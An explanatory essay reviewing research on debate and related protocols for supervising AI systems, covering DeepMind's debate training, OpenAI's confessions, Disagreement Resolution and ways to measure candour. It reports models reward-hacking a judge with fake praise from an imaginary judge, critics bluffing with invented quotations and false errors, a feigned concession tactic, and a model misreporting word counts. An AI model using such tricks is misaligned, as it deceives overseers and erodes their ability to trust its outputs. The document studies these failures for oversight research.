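Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* examines which of these a model learns. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model does the scoring. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, while the judge received no training during the experiment. This setup imitates a future in which people use an older model to supervise its more capable successor.

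One model played both solver and critic. The solver wrote out a solution with a final answer, and the critic read it and wrote a short critique. The model could reason privately before writing in either role. The judge then gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward r was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. With six favourable verdicts, the solver would earn 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but they create the same incentives as a zero-sum reward.

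Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. Their baseline had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. The other version replaced the judge with a program that checked the solver's final answer against an answer key. This sets an approximate ceiling, since it shows what the model could learn from a judge that never made a mistake. For debate and the baseline, the researchers used the key only to measure the results. People would not have a key for the tasks on which they most need a method like debate.

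### Where the 45% comes from

| Training | Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Judge | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Solver and critic | Judge | 74.7% | Accuracy levels off |
| Solver alone | Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

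(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

Out of 1,000 new problems, the solver trained without a critic would get 726 right at its best, the one trained by debate 747, and the one trained on the answer key 773. Debate therefore adds 21 correct answers, compared with 47 for training on the answer key.

The percentage is fragile, because the gap is small and the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling had been one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had been one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

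In another respect, the figure understates debate's advantage, because it compares each method at its peak. Trainers need the right answers to find the baseline's peak, and without them could easily train for too long and end up with a solver that scores well below 72.6%. A method that stays near its peak may be more useful to them than two extra points at the peak.

### Fooling the judge with and without a critic

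To track judge hacking, the researchers measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

The lone solver's most common trick was to write comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in numerical order. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

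The solver assumed that the afternoon would begin with letter 9 and answered 128. But letter 9 might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, or the secretary might have finished it before lunch. Counting these possibilities gives 704. The real judge approved the solver's answer, which came with an argument padded with remarks from an imaginary Bob, who found no flaws, and an imaginary judge, who praised the logic.

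The judge also became more superficial as this training went on, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the debates, it kept working through solutions step by step. The solver trained by debate did not learn the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Slower training may account for part of the difference. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly would take longer to discover how to fool a judge. However, slow learning doesn't easily explain debate's higher peak. Both players also seem to have stopped improving after about 40% of training, and the solver's accuracy did not then collapse as it had in the baseline.

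Kenton and colleagues found signs that skill at fooling a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When rewards were based on the answer key, the model earned much more on problems it had trained on than on new ones, but the difference was far smaller when rewards came from a judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills are specific to particular kinds of problem. If so, a model could learn a trick that works widely from even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool.

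### A critic that stopped conceding

By default, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost". They told it to explain the one error that changed the answer if the solution was wrong, and to say so if the solution was right.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution and, if it found no error, not to suggest that the solution was correct. Critics with either prompt ended up behaving the same way.

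The reward explains why. When the solution is correct, a critic that says so earns 0 if all eight verdicts go to the solver, while a critic that invents an objection earns 0.125 if it sways one verdict. An objection to a wrong solution usually earns much more. The prompt described misleading the judge as a failure in the critic's role, but the reward included no penalty for it.

The critic conceded less often as training went on. An honest critic would have conceded more often, because the solver's accuracy rose from below two-thirds to about three-quarters. Kenton and colleagues noticed the decline when they analysed transcripts, partly with automated help, but they do not report the number of concessions, so its exact size is unknown. Irving and colleagues had expected concessions to fall in a game where a debater who concedes loses.

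Inability probably doesn't explain the decline. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and used the answer key to reward a critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. They then rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which sometimes meant confirming that a solution was right. This critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. A critic could earn either reward by honestly confirming a correct solution, but both rewards require an answer key.

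The late critic in the main experiment attacked in two ways. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, which convinced the judge, or it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

In one debate, the problem was to find every x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The solver correctly answered 64 and 1/4, and ruled out the special case in which the first term is zero. The critic falsely called the solver's handling of that case a "single, outcome-changing error", using a phrase from its instructions to act as an honest broker. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

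A critic can also cast doubt on a correct solution without stating anything false. In another debate, the critic only asked the judge to look carefully at the solver's derivative, which was correct.

Training therefore produced better solutions but a less candid critic. The judge was warned in its instructions that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, which limited the damage. But once a critic objects to everything, the judge can learn only from the content of its objections. If the critic sometimes conceded, the judge would also learn which solutions the critic could not fault. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the solver and still win, but they did not train it, so it is unclear whether it would have kept agreeing after training.

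### Word limits, a weaker judge and draws

The good results with a critic depended on limiting how much it could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless trainers restrict the players.

The word limits tested were 50, 100 and 150, with a penalty for exceeding them. The solver's accuracy held up under all three, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated. One hundred words were enough for one critic to explain that the solver had found the minimum of an expression at a point it could never reach, but a subtler error might need a longer explanation.

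The critic behaved worst when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic relied mainly on bluffs. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it used capitals and bold type for emphasis. The judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations, but the critic swayed it easily.

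Giving the solver a rebuttal made the weak judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level in debates with the stronger judge. The solver's tone did not improve, and its rebuttals also became full of capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic.

Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, or did worse. This is weak evidence against the idea that a critic with no valid objection would settle for a draw, because the effect of allowing draws must depend on how much they are rewarded. If a draw earns less reward than a typical bluff, the critic still has a reason to bluff. Runs with a critic that did not learn alongside the solver were equally disappointing, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two have to train together.

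### Solvers told to give wrong answers

The reward also overrode instructions to be dishonest. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to deceive the judge with a convincing solution that ended in a wrong answer. At first the solvers followed the instruction, though sometimes clumsily, as when one wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Later in training, they stopped following it and solved the problems correctly. Their best accuracy was similar to that of solvers with ordinary instructions, whether or not there was a critic.

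The researchers think this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than disguising an error. The reward therefore pushed the solver towards the truth, although it had pushed the honest broker away from it.

Training did not stop a critic from misleading the judge when Kenton and colleagues had instructed it to. The critic invented arithmetic errors and the weakened judge accepted them, so training gave the critic no incentive to stop. The solver's accuracy improved anyway. Kenton and colleagues regard these as mild tests. A model that had become deceptive through earlier training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

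### A false concession as a tactic

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that used smaller models and easier maths problems. The debaters were copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the debate, the solver proposed a solution, the critic commented, the solver replied and the critic had the last word. During training, the critic learned to say in its first comment that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in strong language in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. Counting the critic's concessions would therefore overestimate its candour. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on.

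The solver nevertheless became more accurate. This is possible because training compared several attempts at the same problem, so it mattered only whether correct attempts scored better than wrong ones. Even a poor judge that accepted only 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones would give correct solutions a higher average score.

With the weaker judge, accuracy was between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on the answer key, the same order as at DeepMind. The evidence is preliminary because the main results come from one random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

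It is unclear why the judge hacking was worse there than at DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of its easier problems before training, and they think this led the researchers to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. They do not say that either difference caused the hacking. The critic having the last word cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the main experiment. Length may have contributed, since the Qwen critic could write several hundred words per turn and DeepMind's critic had come to dominate the debates when it had no word limit.

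### Training an estimator to be calibrated

Guan and Hou tried to train one side to be well calibrated instead of to win. They used the prover-estimator protocol, in which the estimator gives probabilities for the prover's subclaims. Stronger models supplied the correct labels, and training rewarded the estimator for a low Brier score. The questions were about short stories, and the debaters were small Llama models with one to eight billion parameters.

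The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% throughout. In a sample debate with a larger estimator, the estimates remained near 50% even though the model had the relevant passage. The prover often produced subclaims that were barely related to the original claim.

According to the abstract, the models converged to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or carried no information, but the results show little sign that the models learned to exploit the estimator. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its original behaviour stayed almost flat, so the prover had hardly learned anything.

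Guan and Hou argue that small scale is not the only problem, because incentives that are good in theory do not guarantee that a model can learn from them. They may be right, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. Their experiment does not show whether more capable models would learn to state calibrated probabilities under these incentives.

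### Earlier training with assigned sides

Older experiments gave each debater an answer to defend. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* described debaters that trained by playing against themselves, before a judge that had trained on questions with known answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the project did not significantly improve judge accuracy.

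Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama model to debate stories that the judge could not read, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The model's estimated chance of beating an average version of itself from across the training rose from 31% to 67%. When they trained a model to persuade the same judge without an opponent, it also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

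The debater learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the adviser came to quote less and repeat itself more. Refuting the opponent seems to have mattered little, since judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two advisers who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from giving evidence to a judge who lacked it. The format could not show whether training discouraged concessions, because it required one of the two debaters to defend a wrong answer to the end.

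### Paying separately for admissions

Some researchers have moved away from rewarding models for winning. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to benefit from the different lines of reasoning that come up when several models discuss a problem. OpenAI kept its usual reward for good answers and added a separate one for admitting to bad ones.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a report on its own answer. In the report, the model states which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and what the model was unsure about. A separate scoring model rewards this confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer. A model that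 cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it, whereas DeepMind's critic lost by admitting that it had found no flaw.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its first three sentences 12, 18 and 12, although they contained 11, 19 and 20 words. A hurried grader might have accepted the labels. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

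Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it hid is larger. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. The 4.4% figure excludes false confessions, in which the model admits to a violation it did not commit.

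In another experiment, which bears more directly on judge hacking, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The answers' scores rose while their true accuracy fell, as in DeepMind's baseline. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its violations.

OpenAI's explanation is that giving a truthful account, backed by evidence, is easier than inventing a consistent story that will get past the scorer. Debate rests on a similar assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and either assumption could fail with a more capable model. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data. Most failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake, and rewarding honesty cannot make a model report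 a mistake it hasn't noticed.

Confessions also leave the original answer unchanged. The chef's letter still has the wrong word counts, and a reader who never sees the confession gets no warning.

That separation would be awkward in a debate. If the critic had to confess before the verdict and the judge could read the confession, admitting a bluff would lose the critic votes, so it would again have a reason to hide the bluff. If the judge could not read the confession, the critic could admit to a bluff and still mislead the judge with it. Researchers could find the bluffs afterwards, but the confession would not help the judge reach the right verdict.

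## An AI protocol that lets either side concede

DeepMind's critic stopped conceding because every concession reduced its reward. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the reward for winning. In its protocol, Disagreement Resolution, two models look for the right answer together, and either may adopt the other's answer at any turn. Jiang and colleagues gave existing models these instructions without training them, so the results show how models behave under the new rules but not what they would learn from being trained under them.

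### One puzzle, turn by turn

Two models first answer a multiple-choice question separately. If their answers differ, each reads the other's answer and reasoning, then does three things:

1. It names the points in dispute and says whose argument is stronger on each.
2. It reconsiders how confident it is, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other model's, and writes out its reasoning again.

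Both models reply at the same time, so neither sees the other's new message until the next turn. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. A weaker model then judges the outcome and may reject an answer that both models support.

In the formal description, each model looks for a crux, the disputed premise or step that causes the disagreement. But in their prompt, Jiang and colleagues asked for "every concrete conflict", so a model could list several without identifying which one matters.

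One test question is a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and pick out the correct intermediate result. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24.

| Turn | GPT-4o's answer | Claude Sonnet 4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 3/7 |
| 1 | 3/7, high confidence | 6, medium confidence |
| 2 | 6, high confidence | 3/7, high confidence |
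| 3 | 3/7, high confidence | 3/7, high confidence |

In the first turn each model persuaded the other, so they swapped answers and still disagreed. Claude was wrong to concede. GPT-4o gave three answers in three turns and claimed high confidence in each. Claude named the real crux only in the third turn, when it pointed out that GPT-4o's route to 24, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves a 7 unused. GPT-4o changed its answer in that same turn, before it could read the objection, so the models reached the right answer without discussing the unused 7.

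When the same two models debated the puzzle, GPT-4o had to defend the answer 6 for five rounds. By the fourth round it admitted that Claude's solution was valid, but it kept arguing that fractions complicated things. The judge still chose the right answer.

### Double crux

Jiang and colleagues took the idea of the crux from double crux, a method that the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit organisation, teaches at workshops on reasoning. Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*, explains it with school uniforms. Suppose Ana wants uniforms and Ben does not. They look for a second statement, such as "uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes", that meets three conditions:

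- Ana believes it and Ben does not.
- Ana would give up her support for uniforms if she learned that it was false.
- Ben would come to support uniforms if he learned that it was true.

They first make the disagreement specific. Each then lists possible cruxes alone before they compare. When they find a shared crux, each imagines it being true and then false, to check that the answer would change their mind. If the crux is still too vague to test, they look for another one beneath it. They succeed when both accept that schools should have uniforms if the crux is true and should not if it is false, even though they still disagree about whether it is true.

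In a later version for the organisation's handbook, Sabien points out that people who argue to win have a reason to hide their cruxes, perhaps by burying the one that matters in a list of eleven supporting points. Double crux requires them to reveal it, so participants must be candid and also give their real reasons.

The handbook acknowledges that no one has formally studied the method. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argued that its benefits come mainly from virtues its users must already have, such as a willingness to cooperate, and that good philosophers disagree more productively without it. Most considered beliefs rest on many reasons, so two people will seldom have a single reason on which both their views depend.

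The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* supports this objection. For eight weeks in 2023, 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. One of the best cruxes they found would be expected to narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. The two groups' cruxes mostly differed. Requiring an answer by 2030 also ruled out some longer-term questions that might have mattered more.

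An exam question is easier to resolve, because one wrong step often decides it. But models may not know what their answers depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 world events many times. It compared the cruxes a model predicted with the factual points on which the forecasts actually differed. Before one game, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but the forecasts differed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. Overall, the predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have.

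Models in Disagreement Resolution have an easier task because they compare two finished arguments instead of guessing in advance. Reber and colleagues similarly recommend comparing finished forecasts. But two forecasts of a basketball game typically revealed only 4 distinct cruxes, while nine forecasts revealed 28.

### What the judges got right

The main experiment used 620 questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three collections of expert-level problems. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions where two models had disagreed without being told to and one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, the small model whose accuracy fell sharply after debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

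| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better adviser of the pair, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

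Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model pair, judge and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. But debate did badly here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge could have scored 50% by guessing. Judges who read the two models' arguments without any exchange between the models scored nearly 8 points more than judges of the debates. Most of Disagreement Resolution's 13-point lead over debate therefore comes from debate's poor results, and its gain over arguments without an exchange is only 5 points.

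That gain came entirely from the pair of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did slightly better when the advisers never spoke to each other. A judge who always believed the better adviser in each pair, Claude in one and Kimi in the other, would have been right 64.6% of the time with no discussion. A supervisor may not know which adviser is better, but could find out by testing both on questions with known answers.

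In a stronger test of the protocol, Jiang and colleagues removed questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so that always trusting the same model would score only about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, judges were right about 59% of the time after Disagreement Resolution and 42% after debate. This suggests the discussion moved models towards the truth as well as towards the stronger partner.

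With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest of three judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two more capable ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a better judge can learn something from hearing opposing arguments. They made this comparison with only one pair of advisers, and all the models are now well behind the best available.

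### Agreement traps

The choice of judge mattered little in Disagreement Resolution because the judge had little to decide. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases. When they did, GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, although its instructions allowed it to override them. The judge's accuracy was therefore almost the same as the share of questions on which the models agreed on the correct answer.

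Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both models settle on the wrong answer. Their published scores imply that this happened on roughly 35% of the questions. One model always started with the right answer, so in each trap a model gave up a correct answer for a false one. In a debate, the judge would still have heard someone defend the correct answer.

The protocol did worst on Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude. The judges were right about 38% of the time, compared with 57% when they read the same advisers separately. Jiang and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may be too hard for a judge to follow. That can't explain much of the low score, since the judge almost always accepted the answer the models agreed on. More likely, the discussion removed correct answers that the judge would have seen in independent advice.

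In theory, good calibration should prevent this. Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of both models ending on the right answer is at least

1 − 8β

where β is the worse of the two models' Brier scores. In the experiment, though, models could report only low, medium or high confidence, which the researchers scored as 25%, 50% and 75%. Even a model that was always right and always highly confident would have a β of (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625. The guarantee would then be 50%, no better than a coin toss. The theorem may be correct, but these confidence reports can't show that it protects anyone from agreement traps.

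Adding more models would not necessarily help. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) analyses groups of models that read one another's answers and revise their own. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a group's expected accuracy falls as more members share the same misconception. One of its remedies is to pass only the most varied answers to the next round, so that several copies of one mistake do not outweigh a dissenting answer.

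Disagreement Resolution can't use that remedy when both models start out wrong in the same way, because the discussion begins only if they disagree. The 620 test questions excluded all such cases.

### Cooperating without having to agree

Another protocol is also cooperative but leaves any remaining disagreement to the judge. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of models whether GPT-4's responses contained mistakes. In their collaborative debate, each model adds evidence that the other has missed, accepts the other's correct points and looks for weaknesses in its own case. A program checks that quotations match the source exactly, which would have caught the invented quotations that DeepMind's critic used.

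Chen and colleagues compared this protocol with a competitive debate and a debate in which the models tried to reach consensus. The scores below are averages over ten runs, and the first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Debaters | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative | Better model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
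| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 77.3 |

Competitive debaters often made up evidence or overstated their certainty. Models seeking consensus tended to repeat each other, and a strong model sometimes abandoned a correct judgement to agree with a weaker one. Collaborative debate did better than either, but it beat consensus by less than 3 points. In the third row, GPT-4o-mini would have done better without a partner.

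The scoring also exaggerates how badly competition did. Chen and colleagues used F2, a measure that penalises a missed mistake much more than a false alarm. If 60% of the responses contained mistakes, a judge who rejected all of them would score 88, more than any average in the table. In a competitive debate, one side has to argue that the response is fine, so the judge approves more responses and loses many points whenever one of them contains a mistake.

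Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment. They prove that collaborative debate can do no worse than competitive debate, but they compare the worst stable outcome of competition with the best stable outcome of collaboration. They also define collaborative debaters as having the goal of informing the judge, so the proof does not cover debaters with other goals.

### If one model is not cooperating

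Jiang and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the advisers "generally adhere to the instructions and produce reliable reasoning". They add that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that most of these protocols exist to help a judge find errors made by models that may be deceptive, so the assumption sets aside much of the reason for oversight.

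The two formats do not seem equally vulnerable. Suppose an honest model has the right answer, and a dishonest one defends a false answer and never gives it up. Let c be the chance that the honest model gives in, and q the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the two still disagree. The judge is then right with these probabilities:

- Debate: q
- Disagreement Resolution: (1 − c) × q

In the experiment, models with the right answer gave in about a third of the time to partners who were supposed to be cooperating. If the correct model concedes at that rate (c = 1/3) and the judge settles half of disputes correctly (q = 1/2), debate reaches the right answer 50% of the time and Disagreement Resolution 33%. Disagreement Resolution's gains come from models conceding when they are wrong, which a determined liar never does. If the judge settles disputes equally well in both formats, as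 this calculation assumes, Disagreement Resolution is less accurate than debate whenever c is above zero.

An adversarial format therefore keeps the honest answer in front of the judge, whatever the liar says. If the judge also rewards winning, each side has a reason to look for the other's lies, which is why Irving and colleagues kept their game zero-sum. The judge can still reach the wrong verdict. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, weak judges did no better than guessing after the debates, and DeepMind's critic learned to bluff. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes known failures of debate between models, including rhetoric that can fool judges and human-like social dynamics that can bias a group's answer.

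Jiang and colleagues varied how the advisers behaved. On the 126 GPQA questions for GPT-4o and Claude, they told one model to flatter its partner, told it to resist agreement, or had it send the most persuasive of several draft messages. The number of correct verdicts stayed between 84 and 90. The experiment did not test an adviser told to defend an answer it believed to be false.

Sabien's handbook uses a bag of marbles, 70% of them black, to defend assuming good faith between people. Someone who has to guess the colour of each marble drawn will make the fewest mistakes by always guessing black. Likewise, if most people argue honestly, assuming that everyone does will lead to the fewest misjudgements. This advice is sensible when all mistakes are about equally harmful, but it suits AI supervision less well, because trusting one deceptive model with dangerous work could do more harm than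 wrongly suspecting many honest ones.

A supervisor could combine the two formats. The models could concede, but whenever one gave up an answer, a fresh copy that had not read the discussion would defend that answer before the judge. This would take more computing power and would sometimes bring back an error that a model had rightly abandoned, but it would also put the correct answer back in front of the judge in all of Jiang and colleagues' agreement traps.

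## How to measure candour in a debate

Jiang and colleagues tested Disagreement Resolution by counting how often the judge ended with the right answer. That count is useful to anyone who needs reliable supervision, but it is a poor measure of candour, because two models that sincerely believe a false answer will mislead the judge and a debater who bluffs for the true answer will help. Candour depends on how well a speaker's statements match their beliefs, so researchers have to observe both.

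### What the experiments recorded

| Setting | What the researchers measured | Truth known? | Belief measured apart from speech? | Anything tested outside the debate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School league, Schueler and Larned | Test scores, graduation, college entry | Not for the debate topics | No | Yes, everything |
| University tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues | Private estimates, confidence, donations | Yes, for the factual statements | Yes | Only beliefs about the same motions |
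| Classroom controversy, Smith and colleagues | Achievement test, attitude survey, observers' records | No | Attitudes only | Only learning about the same issues |
| Persuading or agreeing, Felton and Crowell | Coded concessions and other moves | No | No | Essays, in related experiments |
| People judging AI debates, Carro and colleagues | Judge accuracy and confidence | Yes | For judges, not debaters | A related question, with no clear result |
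| A critic helping a weak judge, Elasky and colleagues | Judge's verdicts on code and logic | Yes | No | No |
| Debate training, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Solver's accuracy, stability of the judge | Yes | No | Only new problems of the same kind |
| Disagreement Resolution, Jiang and colleagues | Judge accuracy, changes of answer, confidence | Yes | Confidence only | No |

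None of these experiments compared a speaker's private belief with the same speaker's public claims on a question with a known answer. Schwardmann and colleagues came closest. They knew how likely each debater privately thought a factual statement was to be true, but didn't check what the debater then told the judges about it. The AI experiments have answer keys, which show when a judge was wrong but not whether the debater who misled the judge knew the correct answer.

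The judge's stability is an even less direct measure of candour. DeepMind's judge stayed fairly reliable while the critic was learning not to concede. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that the critic classifies answers better than the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. A critic could pass both checks and still raise objections it had no reason to believe.

### Why counting concessions misleads

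Counting the concessions in a transcript is an easy but flawed way to measure candour, because a speaker who concedes to everyone would get the highest score.

Jiang and colleagues published figures that show how large this problem can be. They sorted each model's moves into four kinds: keeping a right answer, keeping a wrong one, dropping a wrong answer for the right one, and dropping a right answer for a wrong one. For each model, the four percentages add up to 100, so each is a share of all that model's moves. They count a move only if the two models still disagreed before it. They don't state whether they pooled all turns and benchmarks or averaged them another way.

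The percentages are therefore easy to misread. GPT-4o dropped a right answer in 36.1% of its moves and kept one in only 5.8%. It held a right answer before 41.9% of its moves, then, and dropped it in 86% of those (36.1/41.9), though the 36.1% alone might suggest that it kept most of its right answers. Jiang and colleagues do not report such rates, so the ones below are calculated here from their percentages.

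| Model | Conceded, as a share of all moves | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% | 86% | 0 points |
| GLM-4.6 | 66% | 69% | 59% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 49% | 44% | 4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 35% | 48% | 27% | 21 points |

Simply counting concessions would wrongly rank GPT-4o as more candid than Kimi. GPT-4o conceded most often, but it did so at almost the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Kimi's concessions were the least frequent but the most informative about whether it was right.

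The last column can serve as a measure, which I will call selectivity:

s = P(concedes | own answer is wrong) − P(concedes | own answer is right)

Candour can be measured as the rate at which a speaker concedes wrong answers minus the rate at which they concede right ones. The difference runs from −1 to 1. A speaker who concedes every wrong answer and no right one scores 1. One who concedes regardless of the truth, whether always, never or at random, scores 0. Medical researchers rate diagnostic tests with the same kind of difference, called Youden's index. Because a speaker who never concedes and one who always does both score 0, evaluators should report the two rates alongside the difference.

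The four scores do not rank the models fairly, because each model faced only one partner, and conceding wisely is easier when the partner explains errors well. The samples are also small. If each of the roughly 250 questions for Kimi's pair supplied one independent move, the 95% interval for Kimi's score of 21 points would run from about 9 to 33, and the intervals for the other three models would include zero. Selectivity also ignores partial concessions, such as limiting a claim, and it requires questions with known answers.

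More importantly, selectivity measures whether concessions follow the truth, and a candid speaker's concessions follow her beliefs. GPT-4o might have been persuaded every time it gave up a right answer. In that case it was gullible, but it was also candid. Researchers could test this by asking speakers in private, before each turn, which answer they think is right:

c = P(concedes | privately thinks own answer wrong) − P(concedes | privately thinks own answer right)

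A gullible but candid speaker would score close to 0 on s and close to 1 on c. A critic that found no flaw but always claimed one would score 0 on both. DeepMind's researchers had an answer key, so they could calculate s for their critic at each stage of training.

### Brier scores, private and public

Most disagreements involve degrees of confidence, which a count of concessions can't capture. The Brier score takes them into account by averaging the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. Suppose three debaters make the same five claims, four of which are true.

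| Debater | Stated confidence | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80% in every claim | 0.16 |
| Jack | 100% in every claim | 0.20 |
| Kemal | 95% in each true claim, 30% in the false one | 0.02 |

Ines's Brier score is (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²)/5 = 0.16. She is perfectly calibrated, since she says 80% and is right 80% of the time. Kemal scores much better because he also knows which claim is doubtful. The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so a debater could improve it by studying harder without becoming more candid.

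Comparing a private score with the public one distinguishes overclaiming from sincere overconfidence. If Jack privately thinks each claim is 80% likely, he is as well informed as Ines but overclaims by 20 points in public. If he is also certain in private, he is overconfident but sincere.

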